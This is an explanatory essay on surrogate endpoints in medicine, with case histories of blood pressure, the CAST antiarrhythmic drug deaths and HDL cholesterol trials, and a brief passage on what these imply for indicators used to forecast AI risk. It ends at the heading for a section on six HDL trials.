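# When a plausible mechanism misleads: failed surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for AI indicators

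## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why does a known mechanism make one persuasive?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when they test a medical treatment. For example, people take blood-pressure pills to avoid strokes, but strokes are rare and take a long time to occur, whereas blood pressure responds to a drug within weeks. Researchers testing a new pill therefore have good reason to measure blood pressure and infer the effect on strokes. They have used surrogate endpoints for decades, often successfully. In several well-documented cases, though, the measurement improved while patients fared no better or died more often, even though doctors had an excellent biological explanation of why the treatment should work.

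The standard definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). A *clinical outcome*, such as death, a heart attack or a disability, concerns how a person feels, functions or survives. A *marker* (the glossary has "biomarker") is a characteristic measured as an indicator of a healthy or diseased process in the body, or of the body's response to a treatment. Blood pressure counts as a marker and a stroke as an outcome, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure usually feels fine.

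A *risk marker* predicts who will suffer the outcome, and it may do so without causing anything. A *surrogate endpoint* must meet a higher standard, because researchers use it to judge whether a treatment works. The glossary lists several grounds for trusting one, including evidence about how the disease works. That evidence describes a *mechanism*, the chain of causes said to lead from the marker to the outcome. The mechanism for blood pressure is among the strongest. High pressure strains the arteries, which stiffen, narrow or weaken over the years until one in the brain blocks or bursts and the tissue it fed dies.

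### Blood pressure as a risk marker, and in a trial

The evidence that blood pressure is a risk marker comes from studies that follow large numbers of people over time. *Association of Blood Pressure With Cause-Specific Mortality in Mexican Adults* reports 574 deaths from stroke between the ages of 35 and 74 among adults followed for a median of 15.5 years. Each 20 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) lower systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was associated with a 48% lower rate of death from stroke. This corresponds to a *relative risk* (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) of 0.52, where 1 would mean no difference.

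The estimate has a 95% *confidence interval* of 0.47 to 0.59. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, the interval can be read as the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An interval that included 1 would be consistent with no difference, but this one is well below 1. *Age-specific association between blood pressure and vascular and non-vascular chronic diseases* reports the same steady rise in risk among almost half a million adults in China, with each extra 10 mm Hg associated with a 36% higher risk of major vascular disease.

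None of this shows whether lowering someone's blood pressure prevents a stroke. People with low pressure differ from people with high pressure in weight, diet, income and much else, and some of those differences may explain why they have fewer strokes. A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the treatment. With enough patients, the two groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. The comparison group often receives a *placebo*, a dummy pill that looks like the real one, so that neither hope nor extra attention favours one group.

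*The Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program* describes such a trial, published in 1991. The investigators screened 447,921 people aged 60 and over and found 4,736 with the type of high blood pressure they wanted to study. They gave 2,365 of them drugs (a low-dose diuretic first, then others if needed) and 2,371 a placebo. After five years, average systolic pressure was 143 mm Hg in the treated group and 155 in the placebo group, and 5.2% of treated patients had had a stroke, compared with 8.2% of those on placebo. That is about 30 fewer strokes for every 1,000 people treated. The relative risk, allowing for when the strokes occurred, was 0.64, and the published significance level implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.82.

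The trial result is close to what the Mexican figures predict. If a blood pressure 20 mm Hg lower goes with a relative risk of 0.52, then one 12 mm Hg lower should go with about 0.68 (0.52 raised to the power 12/20), and the trial found 0.64. The comparison is rough because it sets deaths from stroke in one country against all strokes in another, but lowering blood pressure seems to give most of the benefit of having had lower pressure all along. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, count this kind of agreement between population studies and trials as support for blood pressure as a surrogate.

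### Why researchers use surrogates at all

They save an enormous amount of time and money. How much depends on how common the outcome is, and a small calculation gives the idea. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. For an outcome that strikes a proportion p₁ of untreated patients and p₂ of treated ones, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

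n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the stroke rates of the 1991 trial, 8.2% and 5.2%, this comes to about 1,090 patients per group, or some 2,200 in all, and each of them needs five years of follow-up. For a marker, where d is the difference in averages that the researchers hope to see and s is the spread (standard deviation) between patients, the formula is

n = 7.85 × 2s² ÷ d²

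If the standard deviation is 20 mm Hg, a trial to detect the same 12 mm Hg difference would need 44 patients per group, or 88 in all, and would take a few months.

Stroke was fairly common among those elderly patients. For a drug that cuts a rarer outcome from 2% to 1.5%, the first formula gives about 10,800 patients per group, or 21,600 in total, while the blood-pressure trial still needs only 88. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care explains in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (2020) that the sizes differ because every participant has a blood pressure that can change, whereas most participants in an outcome trial never have the event and so add little information.

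Trials that count clinical events can be large and long. The 18 placebo or no-treatment trials of blood-pressure drugs that Lassere and colleagues analysed, all of which counted strokes, had between 825 and 17,354 patients and lasted from one to eight years on average. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of whether finasteride could prevent prostate cancer. To detect an effect on symptomatic disease or death, the investigators could have needed more than 50,000 men. By counting cancers found on biopsy instead, they needed about a third as many. But many cancers found on biopsy never cause trouble. About 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer without symptoms, while 9% develop clinical disease and fewer than 3% die of it.

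*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate, use one as their primary outcome, the result on which the trial's conclusion rests. Surrogates are attractive because they allow smaller, shorter trials, but the paper notes that such trials can miss harms. A trial with 88 patients and a few months of follow-up is too small and too short to reveal a rare or delayed harm, so the surrogate's failure could go undetected.

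### The three-step inference

Anyone who relies on a surrogate reasons more or less as follows:

1. The marker predicts the clinical outcome.
2. The treatment improves the marker.
3. Therefore the treatment improves the clinical outcome.

NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) describes how heart doctors in the 1980s applied the same reasoning to irregular heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on antiarrhythmic drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on placebo.

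The argument is invalid, as an everyday example shows. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer, and scrubbing fades the stains, but scrubbing does not prevent cancer, because smoking causes both the stains and the tumours. The mistake is easy to see here because the common cause is well known. It is much harder to spot when the marker is a laboratory value and the common cause is unknown.

The mistake is to confuse two comparisons. Saying that the marker predicts the outcome compares people who have high values with people who have low ones. Saying that the treatment improves the outcome compares what would happen to the same people with and without it. The first comparison is enough to establish a risk marker, but a surrogate endpoint needs the second, which no amount of data on untreated people can supply. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make"; they require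 that the treatment's effect on the marker predict its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates in cancer research usually predict how individual patients will fare, but more rarely predict whether a treatment will help.

### What the mechanism adds

Two further premises would make the argument work. The first is that the marker lies on the causal path to the outcome, and that changing it the way this treatment does also changes the outcome. The second is that the treatment does nothing else that affects the outcome much.

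A well-established mechanism is evidence for the first premise. It rules out the stained-finger case and gives a reason to expect that the link between marker and outcome will hold when someone intervenes, so doctors are right to ask for a mechanism before they trust a correlation. But understanding the disease doesn't establish the second premise, which is about the drug. A researcher can fully understand how cholesterol clogs arteries without knowing how a given pill affects the blood's tendency to clot.

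*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) recounts how doctors long assumed that taking oestrogen with progestin after the menopause would protect women's hearts, partly because the treatment lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. A placebo-controlled trial found that the treatment raised the number of cardiac events. The paper suggests that the hormones made the blood in the coronary arteries more prone to clot, although that explanation came after the result. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do reduce heart attacks and deaths, even though the marker and its mechanism are the same as for hormone therapy.

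Even the first premise is harder to meet than it seems. The same paper discusses adenomas, benign growths in the bowel from which colorectal cancer is thought to develop. Suppose the cancer can develop no other way, and that among 1,000 untreated people, 300 have an adenoma, of which 270 are harmless and 30 will turn malignant. If a drug prevents 100 of the harmless adenomas, the marker falls by a third, but 30 people still get cancer. Adenomas as a category do cause cancer, so the mechanism is correct, but the drug prevented only adenomas that would never have become malignant.

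A mechanism persuades people easily partly, I think, because they check any causal story link by link, and each link may pass. The drug could still have another action, or the disease could develop by another route. Either could make the conclusion wrong, but checking the story more carefully won't reveal them because they aren't part of it. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects of the treatment, outside the disease process, the most likely reason for surrogates to fail.

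American regulators count a known mechanism as evidence for a surrogate, but not as enough to validate it. For a "validated" surrogate, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group requires a clear mechanistic rationale and clinical data showing that effects on the marker predict a specific clinical benefit. If there is a strong rationale from mechanism or population studies but not enough of these clinical data, the surrogate is classed as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease on that basis, but it has required further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

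Trials established blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets complained that doctors were prescribing calcium channel blockers, then a fairly new class of blood-pressure drug, although no completed randomised trial had shown that they prevented heart disease or death in people treated for high blood pressure alone. Lassere and colleagues later pooled trials of these and other classes of blood-pressure drug. They found that a drug would have to lower systolic pressure by about 7.1 mm Hg more than placebo before we could confidently predict any reduction in strokes. They found no such threshold for deaths from all causes. Although high blood pressure clearly kills people, these trials show it to be a good surrogate for stroke but leave it unproven as a surrogate for survival.

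### The same inference about AI

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence also measure one thing because they cannot observe another. An *AI indicator* is a measurement of AI systems or their development, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, that someone takes as a sign of a later capability or harm, the *target event*. Some target events have already happened, so researchers can compare the indicator with the record. Others, such as the permanent loss of human control over an AI system, have never happened, and the evidence for their indicators is weaker than it was for any of the medical markers above. Cardiologists had thousands of deaths to show that their marker predicted the outcome, and they were wrong only about what this implied for treatment. If an event has never happened, nobody has observed it together with the indicator, so the causal story may have to support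 the prediction as well as any claim that improving the indicator makes the event less likely. Researchers also cannot run the confirmatory trial that the FDA asks for when a surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict benefit.

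## Why did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats kill patients?

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine, three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, in people who had survived a heart attack. Over an average of ten months, encainide and flecainide caused roughly one extra death for every 20 patients who took them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so the mistake was in assuming that this would prevent deaths.

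### The reasoning before the trial

A heart attack cuts off the blood supply to part of the heart muscle, and the damage disturbs the electrical signals that time each beat. Many survivors have *extra ventricular beats*, in which the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, contract before they have filled. A patient can have more than a hundred of these a day without feeling any. Doctors count them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that patients usually wear for a day.

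The argument for treating extra heartbeats had three premises. First, heart attack survivors with many extra beats die at four times the rate of other survivors, according to *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Second, the beats seemed to be part of the cause. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells the standard account, in which an extra beat can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The ventricles then quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm. Third, the drugs suppress extra beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs should prevent sudden deaths.

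The first and third links were supported by good evidence, and any cardiologist could explain the second. The only support for the fourth was the other three. DeMets and Friedman note that the belief was widespread even though earlier trials had not shown that antiarrhythmic drugs prevented deaths.

Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. By April 1989, according to FDA estimates reported in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*, about 200,000 people were taking them, and most probably did not have a life-threatening arrhythmia. The manufacturers had encouraged this wider use. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign with advertisements that played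 down the drugs' tendency to provoke new arrhythmias. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that Bristol-Myers kept promoting encainide for mild arrhythmias after an FDA medical officer had called its brochure "totally unbalanced and unacceptable".

A placebo trial would test whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. A doctor who was already sure that it did had reason to think the trial unethical, since half the patients would go without a drug that might save their lives. But this objection assumes that the drugs work, and if they were harmful, the patients on placebo would be safer.

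### The pilot study

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a smaller study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS), to find out which drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and whether a large trial was feasible. Its investigators randomly assigned 502 heart attack survivors to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or placebo, and followed them for a year. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that encainide, flecainide and moricizine each suppressed the extra heartbeats better than placebo. More than 70% of the patients who started the follow-up phase on one of these three drugs were still taking it at the end. The investigators dropped imipramine and chose the other three for the large trial.

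CAPS gave no sign of serious danger, but Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, states that CAPS was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality. With about 100 patients in each group, if a drug had raised the number of deaths from four to eight, the increase would have looked like chance.

In *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) studied the 100 patients who took a placebo for a year. On a single Holter recording, 27% of them appeared to have responded to treatment, with at least 70% fewer extra beats than before. After six recordings, the figure was 48%. Extra beats vary a great deal from day to day, and in these patients they also became less frequent over the year without any drug.

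Of the placebo patients, 19% died, developed heart failure or had a worse arrhythmia, and their doctors would probably have blamed the drug if they had been taking one. Doctors who prescribed these drugs and watched the results would have seen many apparent successes that had nothing to do with the treatment. They would also have been used to serious events in about one patient in five, with or without the drugs, so they would not have noticed a few more.

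### How CAST worked

CAST began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The investigators also sought people whose hearts pumped less strongly than normal. The average age was 61, and 18% were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

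The most important feature of the design was a phase before randomisation in which the investigators openly gave each patient the drugs, in random order, until they found one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. They randomised only the patients for whom they found such a drug, giving each either that drug or a matching placebo. They excluded patients whose arrhythmias got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this first phase and 1,727 of them (75%) had been randomised.

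This favored the theory, because everyone in the treated group had already shown the desired change in the marker, and anyone with an obvious bad reaction had left. Defenders of the drugs could not blame CAST's result on poor suppression of the extra beats, as they could have if a trial in unselected patients had found no benefit. The comparison was also fair, because the placebo patients too had extra beats that the drugs could suppress, so the two groups differed only in whether they kept taking the drug.

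The investigators had so little expectation of harm that they chose a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. The trial's independent monitoring board, which reviewed results while the trial was running, asked for a stricter standard of proof and added a warning boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman recall that the board did not expect to need that boundary.

### The deaths

The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labelled only X and Y. Three of the 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, compared with 19 of the 571 in the other. These were about 5% of the deaths that the investigators expected by the end of the trial, so the board decided to wait and did not ask which group was which. Early in 1989 the gap widened, and the board learned that the group with more deaths was taking the active drugs. In April it recommended stopping encainide and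 flecainide. The chairman of the trial's steering committee told the Los Angeles Times that he was "truly stunned and shocked".

Because so many people were taking the drugs, the investigators published their early results as fast as they could. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo (relative risk 2.5, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final report followed in 1991, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives its figures as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

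The numbers differ mainly because the final report includes 43 patients and 11 events whose data had not yet reached the trial's centre in the spring of 1989. A breakdown by DeMets and Friedman shows that the final totals include eight people whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo, although the report's summary describes all 89 events as deaths.

| | On encainide or flecainide | On placebo | Extra per 100 treated |
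|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 4.6 |
| 1991 report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 4.8 |
| 1991 report, without the eight people revived | 56 of 755 (7.4%) | 25 of 743 (3.4%) | 4.1 |

By any of these counts, in less than a year the drugs killed four or five of every hundred people who took them, in addition to the three or so who would have died anyway.

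In the final report, 43 patients on the drugs died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest from one, compared with 16 on placebo. So the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had prescribed them to prevent. There were also more deaths from other cardiac causes, 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and most of these followed a new heart attack that left the patient in shock. Three patients on the drugs and five on placebo died of causes unrelated to the heart.

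### Why doctors had not noticed

In CAST, the drugs killed 5% of patients without causing a noticeable rise in non-fatal complications. The drug and placebo groups had similar numbers of non-fatal arrhythmias, fainting episodes, new heart attacks and cases of heart failure, and similar numbers of patients needed a pacemaker or heart surgery. The drugs apparently made new heart attacks deadlier without making them more common.

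Safety monitoring ordinarily relies on non-fatal problems as an early warning. With these drugs the only warning was the deaths, which are not surprising among people who have recently had a heart attack. Among 20 patients like those in CAST, the expected number of deaths over ten months was 0.7 without the drugs and 1.7 with them. A doctor treating 20 such patients could not have detected a difference of one death, and the death would have seemed to confirm that arrhythmias are dangerous.

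Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, observe that the manufacturers' data on more than 3,000 patients had also given no indication of an effect this serious, whereas CAST found it with about 730 treated patients. The excess deaths occurred throughout the follow-up period, which did not fit the traditional idea of how such drugs provoke arrhythmias.

The drugs also looked good because patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress seem to have had healthier hearts to begin with. The CAST investigators later compared 1,778 such patients with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests. The figure was still 34% after adjustment for heart function, medical history and other differences between the groups, which suggests that the usual measurements miss some of what made their hearts healthier.

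Comparing patients who respond to a treatment with those who don't can therefore be misleading. Suppose all the patients take the drugs, which double everyone's risk of death. Over some period, 6% of the responders and 10% of the others die, when 3% and 5% would have died without the drugs. The drugs have killed three in every hundred responders, but a doctor who sees only that responders die less often than the others will naturally conclude that suppressing extra beats saves lives. The responders would have the lower death rate whether the drugs helped, harmed or did nothing.

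The same selection may explain why the placebo group's arrhythmic death rate was unusually low. Pratt and Moye point out that it was about the same as earlier trials had found in heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. By admitting only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, the investigators had probably chosen people at fairly low risk, who had little to gain from treatment even if the theory had been right.

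### Moricizine and CAST-II

When the board stopped the other two drugs, it let moricizine continue. Only 272 patients had entered the moricizine comparison, the drug differs pharmacologically from the other two, and the early trend slightly favoured it. The investigators redesigned the study as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they looked for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks. They also gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks, a period in which everyone in the original trial had taken an active drug.

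That change exposed the danger of the first 14 days, when 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo, or about two extra events per hundred patients. The board stopped CAST-II in 1991, partly for this reason and partly because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. In the long-term phase there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*.

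CAST-II also suggests that the first trial may have underestimated how many patients the drugs killed. If encainide and flecainide killed some patients in the first days of treatment, those deaths occurred in the open phase before randomisation, which had no placebo group. DeMets and Friedman say that the death rate in that phase appeared higher than expected, but nobody could interpret it without a comparison group.

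### What the drugs probably did

The final report, published in 1991, described the mechanisms behind the excess deaths as unknown. Cardiologists have since settled on an explanation, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail.

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane, and the impulse then passes to the next cell. Flecainide blocks these channels, so the impulse travels more slowly. In a healthy heart this can stop an arrhythmia. But in muscle that is short of blood, many of the channels are already inactive, and the drug may slow the impulse drastically or halt it. The impulse then travels around the blocked patch through healthier muscle and reaches the far side late. If the patch can conduct again by then, the impulse passes back through it and travels around the same loop again.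 This circling, called *re-entry*, can drive the ventricles so fast that they stop pumping blood.

On this account, the same property that lets the drugs suppress extra beats also makes a fatal arrhythmia more likely when part of the heart is short of blood. This harm is a *direct effect*, because the drug affects the outcome without acting through the marker. A patient's Holter recording can therefore show well-suppressed extra beats until the day he dies. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, which would fit the additional deaths from shock.

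Karakasis and colleagues call this explanation coherent, but the reasoning that led doctors to prescribe the drugs was coherent too. There is also some evidence for it. Some heart attacks produce a mark called a Q wave on an electrical tracing of the heart. Those that don't often leave living muscle with a poor blood supply. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites an analysis of CAST in which encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after heart attacks without a Q wave, and by only 1.7 after the others. The explanation predicts this difference, but the figures come from a subgroup analysis of a trial whose result was already known.

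### What was known earlier

There was evidence against the drugs well before 1989. The first systematic review of antiarrhythmic drug trials, in 1983, found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. A record of the pilot study in CDEK, a drug database at Washington University in St. Louis, lists four possible explanations: the trials had used the wrong drugs, enrolled too few patients, or chosen the wrong patients, or treating arrhythmias does not affect mortality. The first three were compatible with the theory that suppressing arrhythmias prevents deaths, and were reasons to develop better drugs and run bigger trials. That response was not unreasonable, since many of the trials had been small, but it meant that almost no result short of CAST could count against the theory.

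A more alarming result never reached other doctors. In 1980 a team in Nottingham, England, gave lorcainide, a drug of the same type as flecainide, or a placebo to 95 patients just admitted to hospital with suspected heart attacks. The researchers wanted to know whether lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, and it did so significantly, but nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. John Hampton, a member of the team, recounts this in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an article for the James Lind Library.

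The researchers put this down to chance. The overall death rate was about what they had expected, the causes of death showed no pattern, and they had not specified mortality as an outcome in advance. By the usual rules, such a difference only suggests a hypothesis for another study. But if lorcainide had had no effect on survival, a split at least this uneven would have occurred only about 1.5% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to other work. The researchers published the results in 1993 as an example of publication bias.

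Hampton describes another misjudgement. Before the lorcainide study, his team found that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and reduce its workload, had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack, and so lost interest in them. In *Effects of prophylactic antiarrhythmic drug therapy in acute myocardial infarction* (1993), Teo and colleagues pooled 138 trials with 98,000 patients. Beta-blockers lowered the odds of death by 19%. Class I drugs, the group that includes lorcainide and all three CAST drugs, raised them by 14%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 28%. Anyone who chose between these two kinds of drug by their effect on extra beats would have chosen the kind that raised the odds of death.

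The pooled trials do not show that every antiarrhythmic drug is harmful. Amiodarone, which works differently, appeared to reduce deaths: 77 of 778 patients died, compared with 101 of 779 controls. But that estimate is based on far fewer patients.

Writers disagree about what went wrong. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanisms. Bennett Holman blames drug companies' financial interests and denies that the case counts against mechanistic evidence as such, a view that *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also discusses. The marketing of encainide partly supports Holman because it helps explain why so many people with mild arrhythmias were on the drugs. But it does not explain why a hospital team in 1980 passed over nine deaths, or why the investigators of a government trial planned a test that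 looked only for benefit. The team and the investigators seem simply to have found the theory convincing.

### How many people died?

Nobody counted the deaths outside the trial, and estimates differ widely. The Pink Sheet reported that at a congressional hearing after CAST, the chairman cited an informal survey of cardiologists suggesting up to 3,000 deaths among patients whose arrhythmias were not life-threatening. Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* claimed more than 50,000 deaths over two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use, which would exceed the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

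CAST allows a rough check. The trial found 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients in ten months. If all 200,000 people taking encainide and flecainide in 1989 had been as vulnerable as the trial's patients, there would have been about 9,600 extra deaths over the same period. The true number for these two drugs was probably much lower, because many users had not had a recent heart attack. The largest estimates also include older class I drugs, which many more people took, but the evidence that those drugs caused harm is weaker.

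Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, tested Moore's claim against national statistics. They reasoned that if the new drugs had killed people on this scale, deaths from coronary heart disease should have risen above their trend as sales grew and dropped back after CAST, when sales fell by 75%. Instead, the death rate declined steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. The researchers concluded that the data easily excluded an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

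This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the new drugs, but a toll of a few thousand a year would be too small to show up. The method also detects only changes, and total sales of class I drugs did not grow when encainide and flecainide arrived, so the new drugs largely replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also killing patients, as the pooled trials suggest, those deaths were already part of the trend. The national number of deaths caused by the drugs is therefore uncertain, although the rate among patients like those in CAST is well established.

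### Whom does the result apply to?

In 1989 the CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their findings applied to other patients who might take antiarrhythmic drugs. Guidelines have nevertheless applied them widely. *Selected Updates in Anti-arrhythmic Drug Therapy and Anticoagulants* notes that the 2024 European guidelines still advise against flecainide for people with coronary artery disease who need long-term treatment for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers.

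Some cardiologists now think this goes too far. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) call it overgeneralisation in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, and Karakasis and colleagues argue similarly. Nearly four in five CAST patients had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack. Only about a fifth had normal or nearly normal pumping function, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries. Many probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood. If the re-entry theory is correct, a patient today with stable disease, reopened arteries and a strong heart should be in much less danger than they were.

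Several studies of medical records seem to support this. In one, patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease who took flecainide had a three-year death rate of 9.1%, compared with 19.3% for similar patients on other antiarrhythmic drugs. But a larger study found that patients with obstructed arteries did considerably worse on flecainide and related drugs than on the alternative. None of these studies was randomized. Doctors who know about CAST are likely to reserve flecainide for their healthier patients, which makes the drug look safer, and even careful matching may not remove this bias.

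The case for relaxing the rule therefore depends on a mechanism and on non-randomised comparisons between patients, the same kinds of evidence that supported the drugs before CAST. Both papers acknowledge the problem and ask for randomised trials. One such trial, FLECA-ED, is comparing flecainide with amiodarone in patients with coronary disease but no remaining shortage of blood to the heart. But it studies restoring a normal rhythm during an episode of atrial fibrillation, so it will not show whether taking flecainide for years is safe.

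## Why did raising HDL cholesterol not prevent heart attacks?

People with high levels of HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks than people with low levels. The *HDL hypothesis* is that HDL protects the arteries, so a drug that raises it should prevent heart attacks. Researchers tested this in six large trials with more than 100,000 patients in total, and in every trial the drug raised HDL. The drug increased deaths in one trial and showed no benefit in four. In the sixth, it prevented a modest number of heart attacks, probably because it also lowered LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind.

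The drugs in CAST had a harmful effect of their own, so that trial could not settle whether extra heartbeats contribute to deaths. There is more evidence on HDL, some of it genetic, and it suggests that HDL cholesterol itself does little or nothing to prevent heart attacks.

### How HDL was supposed to protect arteries

Cholesterol does not dissolve in water, so the blood carries it inside particles made of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it to the body's tissues. Some of these particles lodge in artery walls, where immune cells swallow them and swell with cholesterol. Over decades this material builds up into a *plaque*. If a plaque in one of the heart's arteries ruptures, a clot forms on it and can block the artery, causing a heart attack.

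High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can carry cholesterol from cells, including the swollen cells in a plaque, to the liver. Each particle starts as a protein, apolipoprotein A-I, with a little fat. A receptor in the liver called SR-BI takes the cholesterol out of the particle, and the liver disposes of it in bile. If this is how the body clears cholesterol from its arteries, more HDL should mean less plaque.

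Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol in the blood out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles, in exchange for triglycerides, another kind of fat. A drug that blocks CETP therefore keeps cholesterol in HDL, which raises HDL levels, and most of these drugs also lower LDL. Doctors saw both changes as improvements.

However, the liver also removes LDL particles from the blood, so some of the cholesterol that CETP moves out of HDL reaches the liver anyway. Blocking CETP closes this second route, so researchers could not tell from the biology alone whether it would leave less cholesterol in the arteries.

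### Why the case looked strong

In 1977 the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts reported on 2,470 men and women who had started without coronary heart disease. Over about four years 142 of them developed it, and low HDL cholesterol predicted this better than any other blood fat the researchers measured. In 2009 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration published a pooled analysis of 68 studies with 302,430 people. A typical HDL level is around 50 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and each extra 15 mg/dL was associated with a 22% lower risk of coronary heart disease after adjustment for other blood fats, smoking, blood pressure and diabetes.

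HDL also seemed to matter in patients already taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL. MDedge reported an analysis of a trial in which 10,001 people with coronary disease took a low or a high dose of a statin. Those with higher HDL had fewer cardiovascular events, whether their LDL was high or low. According to the article, this suggested that raising HDL might help even patients whose LDL was under control.

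Experiments also supported raising HDL. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, blocking CETP prevented plaque in rabbits, which led to the development of torcetrapib, the first CETP inhibitor. *Intra-coronary Imaging for the Evaluation of Plaque Modifications Induced by Drug Therapies* describes a pilot study in which patients' coronary plaque shrank after five weekly infusions of a variant of apolipoprotein A-I. *Unravelling HDL* cites population studies in which people with gene variants that made CETP less active had less cardiovascular disease. One of these variants was linked to exceptionally long life among Ashkenazi Jews. Carriers had lower LDL as well as higher HDL, so the genetic evidence did not show which of the two protected them.

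### The six trials

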